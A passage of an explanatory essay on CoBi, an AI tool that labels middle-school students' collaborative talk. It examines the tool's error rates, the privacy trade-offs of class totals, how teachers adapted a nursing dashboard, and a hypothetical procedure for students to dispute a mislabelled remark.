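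The software makes this comparison only for remarks that the models have already matched to an agreement. If a class adds "don't talk over others" to its list, different remarks may appear in the fourth phase, but the addition does not change how many remarks count as respectful:

| Part of the measure | Who sets it | Can the class change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The four headings | OpenSciEd | No |
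| Examples under each heading | The class | Yes |
| Behaviours that count as evidence | Researchers | No |
| Trained models and the 0.5 threshold | Researchers | No |
| Results on the chart or tree | The models | Only by talking differently |
| Remarks displayed as examples | The software, with help from the class's examples | Partly |
| What the results mean for the class | Students and teacher | Yes |

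The behaviours that count as evidence come from an existing scheme for collaborative problem solving, and some would surprise a class. For example, "Uh, it's not really working" counts towards community because the speaker is discussing results, and asking others for suggestions counts towards all three agreements. Even if a class decided that community means "show that you care", students could still get credit towards it for reporting that a sensor is broken.

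The class's words may not greatly affect even which examples are displayed. Chandler and colleagues ranked remarks by their similarity to the two classes' phrases, then by their similarity to experts' definitions. The two rankings correlated at .75, so the same remarks would often have appeared near the top of both.

The researchers then compared the class-based ranking with a simple rule that put longer remarks first and a method that sorted remarks by topic. They recruited 33 adults online to rate how well the selected remarks illustrated each agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5. All three scored poorly. The class-based ranking averaged 2.16, significantly below the length rule at 2.38, and the topic method averaged 2.29. However, the adults judged the remarks against general definitions, so the test does not show whether the students would have recognised their own idea of respect.

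Some of the students' phrases are also hard to match with any remark. Not talking over others, for example, doesn't involve saying anything in particular. The remark closest in meaning might be "stop talking over me", which is evidence that somebody broke the agreement. If the respect model matched that remark, the software would display it as an example of respect.

Equity is the largest gap between what classes negotiate and what CoBi detects. In 2023 the screen showed equity in grey because no model existed for it, although students could agree on examples. *Generalizable AI Models for Classifying Student Collaborative Discourse in Classrooms*, from April 2026, still covers only the other three agreements. Students in the two middle-school classes also put ideas about equality under other headings, with "treat everyone equal" under respect and "contribute equally" under community. CoBi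 has models for both headings, but neither compares what different students contribute.

### "We need to do better next time"

The first classroom test involved one teacher and 23 of her students. They were positive about CoBi listening to them and prompting them to reflect. When they discussed their results, they attributed them to their own behaviour, with comments such as "we need to do better next time", and did not consider that CoBi might be wrong. Breideband and colleagues took this as a reason to make the tool more transparent. They describe the test in only a few sentences and don't report how many students reacted this way.

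The models' error rates show why the students should have had doubts. Chandler and colleagues evaluated models intended for such a tool on recordings from 14 teachers' classrooms. The following table converts their results for automatic transcripts into approximate numbers for 1,000 transcribed remarks:

| Agreement | Remarks that really show it | Remarks the model credits | Credited correctly | Missed |
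|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving thinking forward | 120 | 44 | 20 | 100 |
| Commitment to community | 220 | 79 | 33 | 187 |
| Being respectful | 130 | 75 | 29 | 101 |

The models are much better than guessing. A remark that the software credits as respectful is about three times as likely to be respectful as one chosen at random. But most of the remarks credited for each agreement don't fit it, and the models miss about four out of five that do, so a class with a sparse tree might still have been considerate. These figures exclude remarks for which Whisper returned no text.

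Combining many remarks can make a result more reliable, but it did so for only some of the agreements. Two experts watched recordings and rated each agreement from 1 to 5. Across 31 recordings, the models' average results correlated with the experts' ratings at .69 for thinking, .30 for community and .17 for respect. With so few recordings, .17 can't be distinguished from no relationship. The two experts gave similar ratings for respect, so disagreement between them doesn't explain the low correlation. A teacher could reasonably ask a class why its thinking score had fallen since last week, but shouldn't ask that about the respect score.

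Revealing the noticings lets students see when the software has wrongly credited a remark, but not when it has missed a respectful one, because missed remarks never appear on the screen. Before showing the results, a teacher could ask each group to write down one helpful thing that somebody said, and then check how many of these the software found. She could also reveal the noticings before the chart and ask the class to find a mistake. Students who have just found a joke that the software mislabelled may be slower to blame themselves for a low score.

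Breideband and colleagues also planned to let students type in made-up remarks, see how CoBi labelled them and suggest changes. A class could then test an insult that begins with "sorry", or the same compliment in two dialects, without exposing anyone's private conversation. But typed remarks bypass the microphone and the speech recogniser, so students would still need recordings to find out whose speech the software fails to transcribe.

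Researchers in Colorado have also tested an AI partner that comments while students work. It was part of an online worksheet for a lesson in which groups ranked ways of moderating online communities. Every minute, the AI partner sent the group a one-sentence summary of the discussion and some feedback, for example to complicate an idea or connect it with another. The researchers tried it with 49 groups of middle-school students and got usable data from 41. They looked closely at the five groups that used it most.

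Students in those groups often read the feedback aloud word for word, and some were amused or annoyed by it. Some groups worked the feedback into their discussion, while others only acknowledged it. The student at the computer had particular influence, reading the feedback first and shaping how the others took it up. The five groups were the most engaged, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a typical group would react. They still show a practical problem for any tool that invites students to question its results, because one student may decide which results the others hear.

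### Private talk and class totals

Teachers need to see what the software is doing to correct it. In Communications of the ACM, Jeremy Roschelle of Digital Promise and Michael Alan Chang, who led the study of the workshop behind CoBi, argue that teachers should be able to inspect an AI's actions and override them. They also acknowledge that full transparency for teachers could violate students' expectations of privacy in small groups. For example, to judge whether "that's so dumb" was an insult, a teacher would have to hear the conversation before it, which might have been about somebody's boyfriend.

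Sorting talk by subject does not resolve this. Chang and colleagues draw on research that divides classroom talk into three spaces: official academic talk, the "underlife" that the teacher isn't supposed to know about, and a space between them where teachers and students can negotiate what to share. The same words can belong in any of the three. In the workshop, Ricky wanted an AI helper and probably expected teachers to see what students asked it, whereas Akil hoped to ask an AI questions without getting into trouble for talking. They could have asked the same question and disagreed about whether the teacher should know.

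CoBi's class totals protect students from a teacher who might overreact to a remark, and from the consequences of a wrong label. But they also hide how remarks are spread among a group's members and how groups differ from each other. Suppose seven groups each have 10 respectful remarks one week. The next week, one has 2, another has 18 and the rest still have 10. The total is 70 both times, so it gives the teacher no reason to visit the group whose members have fallen out.

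The problems teachers most want help with often occur inside groups. At a session Penuel describes, state science leaders and teacher trainers cited students who hesitate to contribute, one student who dominates, and useful ideas that a group ignores because they come from a low-status member. A class total can't show where any of these problems occur. Chang and Roschelle describe researchers watching a video of students who were working out why Mount Everest moves every year. The group overlooked or dismissed some of its best ideas, and the researchers thought that race and gender could influence whose ideas a group hears. To notice that a group has passed over a good idea, someone has to follow that idea within the group.

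Class totals also make the measure harder to dispute, because a group that never receives its own result can't notice that it is wrong. The noticings are the exception because they quote real students, but they weaken the privacy that the totals protect. Classmates may recognise a quotation even without a name. Breideband and colleagues describe teachers revealing noticings but don't mention the group's consent, whereas under the later plan from Chang and colleagues, the group would approve a quotation first. Everyone whose words or behaviour the quotation reveals should have to approve it, because otherwise three students could outvote the one it embarrasses.

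A better compromise may be to give each group its own results and let it decide what to show the teacher. The results would describe a conversation the students had already heard. The teacher would still see the class totals.

Under this compromise, a group that treats a member badly has a strong reason to share nothing, so each student needs a way to bring in the teacher without the others' approval. This would sometimes expose talk that another student wanted to keep private, but otherwise the students who exclude someone would control the evidence. The class should know the rule before recording starts. Chang and colleagues cite a case in which students rejected a tool whose designers had not addressed concerns such as privacy, and it had to be withdrawn.

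### When teachers change the dashboard

Teachers also change a tool by using it, sometimes in ways they had argued against while helping to design it. *Designing a human centred learning analytics dashboard in use* (2024) followed five nursing teachers at an Australian university as they used a dashboard to discuss simulated hospital shifts with teams of four students. The teachers had worked with the researchers for three years. During the first week of use, the researchers talked to them at the end of each day, and a developer could update the dashboard by the next day. The design changed over the first 16 simulations and then stayed the same for the remaining 40.

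One change was to a graph showing which kinds of communication occurred together in each team's speech, which a language model had labelled. The teachers had helped to design a version with six labels, but when they used it, they found two of them, "handover" and "sharing information", confusing or distracting and asked the researchers to remove them. One teacher said that the six labels were what teachers wanted to see and the remaining four were "what the students want to see". The study didn't include students' views, so her claim about them is untested.

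The simpler graph was easier to explain, but it made different teams look very similar, which the researchers regard as a problem. The same could happen with a school's collaboration dashboard if teachers remove every label that takes time to explain. Students may then have a clear display but nothing to discuss. Before removing a label, someone should use past sessions to check whether the groups still look different without it.

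The teachers also dropped a feature they had requested at the design stage, a page for previewing charts before projecting them for students. In class, it was an extra step that kept them looking at a tablet when they wanted to talk to students, and the small charts on the main screen already served as a preview.

The teachers also experimented with who should control the screen. In the first week, one teacher often led the discussion while a colleague chose the charts. This helped them learn the system, but the colleague sometimes displayed a chart that the first teacher hadn't planned to discuss. Choosing charts also distracted the colleague from watching for students in distress, which was part of the job. They soon went back to having one teacher lead the discussion and choose the charts.

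The teachers' handling of errors is the most worrying part of the study. One teacher said that if a chart didn't reflect what had happened, she told the students there was an issue with the analytics and moved on. Another said that if a discussion was upsetting students, "I might blame the technology" and suggest that it had misread the situation. This is kind to students who were often harsh on themselves, but it teaches them to doubt the software when its results are unwelcome rather than when they are wrong. Teachers who blame the software without checking what happened would not get the record corrected, and neither would the students in CoBi's first test, who blamed themselves without checking the software.

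### A disputed label

The following procedure is hypothetical and does not describe CoBi or any other product. Suppose the class with the water-filter group uses a tool like CoBi only for feedback. Each group can see its own results, and the school keeps the recordings for a week. The software displays "Sorry, that's a dumb idea" under "being respectful". One of the students arguing about the sand said this to the boy who was writing down the measurements. The girl who translates for him thinks the remark shouldn't be there.

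The teacher or any member of the group may challenge a label. A student doesn't need the others' permission to do so, and doesn't have to be the person who spoke or was addressed. If only the speaker could object, nobody would challenge undeserved credit. A student may also be reluctant to complain about someone they have to work with the next day.

The girl sees the transcript, the label, the model's probability of .71, and the behaviour the label is meant to represent, "apologises for one's mistakes". She can play the ten-second clip and the 20 seconds on either side. The other three members can hear the same passage, since they were all at the table. The teacher hears it if the group agrees or if any member asks her to. The class sees nothing while the challenge is open, and the software leaves the remark out of the totals.

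Who makes the correction depends on what is wrong:

| What is wrong | Evidence | Who corrects it | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words or the speaker's name | The recording | The group, or the teacher if its members hear different things | This record |
| The label, under the current definition | The clip and the definition | The group, or the teacher if it can't agree | This record |
| The class's examples of respect | A class discussion | The class | The examples used from the next session |
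| The definition or the model | Corrected labels from many classes | The provider, with teachers and students reviewing any new definition | A new version of the model, after testing |

The transcript matches the recording, so the group turns to the label. The speaker says he was joking, and the boy says it didn't feel like a joke. They may want to talk about that, with or without the teacher, but they don't have to settle it to correct the label. The definition requires an apology for a mistake, and the "sorry" wasn't an apology for anything. The group removes the label, and the group's count for respect falls from 9 to 8. The software records the old label, the new one and the reason, so that a teacher who looks later can tell that people made the change.

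If the dispute had been over whether the remark was encouraging, the definition might not have settled it. The teacher could listen to the clip and ask both students what they took the remark to mean. If she still couldn't decide, she should mark it as disputed and leave it out of the count, because forcing a decision would make the record look more certain than it is.

The girl might also want the remark to count against the group. The tool can't record this because its models detect only positive behaviour. The class can add "don't say sorry and then insult someone" to its examples, which would remind everyone of the norm, but this wouldn't stop the model from crediting the next such remark. The tool should display a notice explaining this when students enter the example.

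The group's correction changes the record immediately but does not change the model. If the model learned from each correction as it came in, one class's decision could change the results in every other class, and a few students could train it to reward a phrase they chose. The provider should collect corrections from many classes and use only recordings that families have agreed to share for training. It should then test the retrained model on classes that supplied none of the corrections, including classes with different accents and tasks.

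The provider also needs more than students' complaints, because students are more likely to report missing credit than undeserved credit. Suppose they had reported half of the roughly 100 respectful remarks that the model missed in the earlier table, and none of the 46 that it wrongly credited. The corrected count would be about 125, close to the true figure of 130, but more than a third of the remarks counted would still be wrongly credited. A model trained on these corrections would probably credit more remarks without becoming more accurate. Each group could therefore check a few remarks that the software picks at random every week, some credited and some not.

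When a new version of the model arrives, the teacher should be able to run it on any old transcripts the school has kept, or at least see a break in the chart where the model changed. Otherwise the class might see its respect score jump because of the update and think that students had become more respectful.

This procedure would need to be stricter if the results counted towards grades. The group could still correct the transcript, but the teacher would have to decide on the label, since all four students would gain from a generous one. She would also have to listen to the passage, whether or not the students wanted her to. Grading would therefore give the group less privacy, and students should know this before they agree to be recorded.
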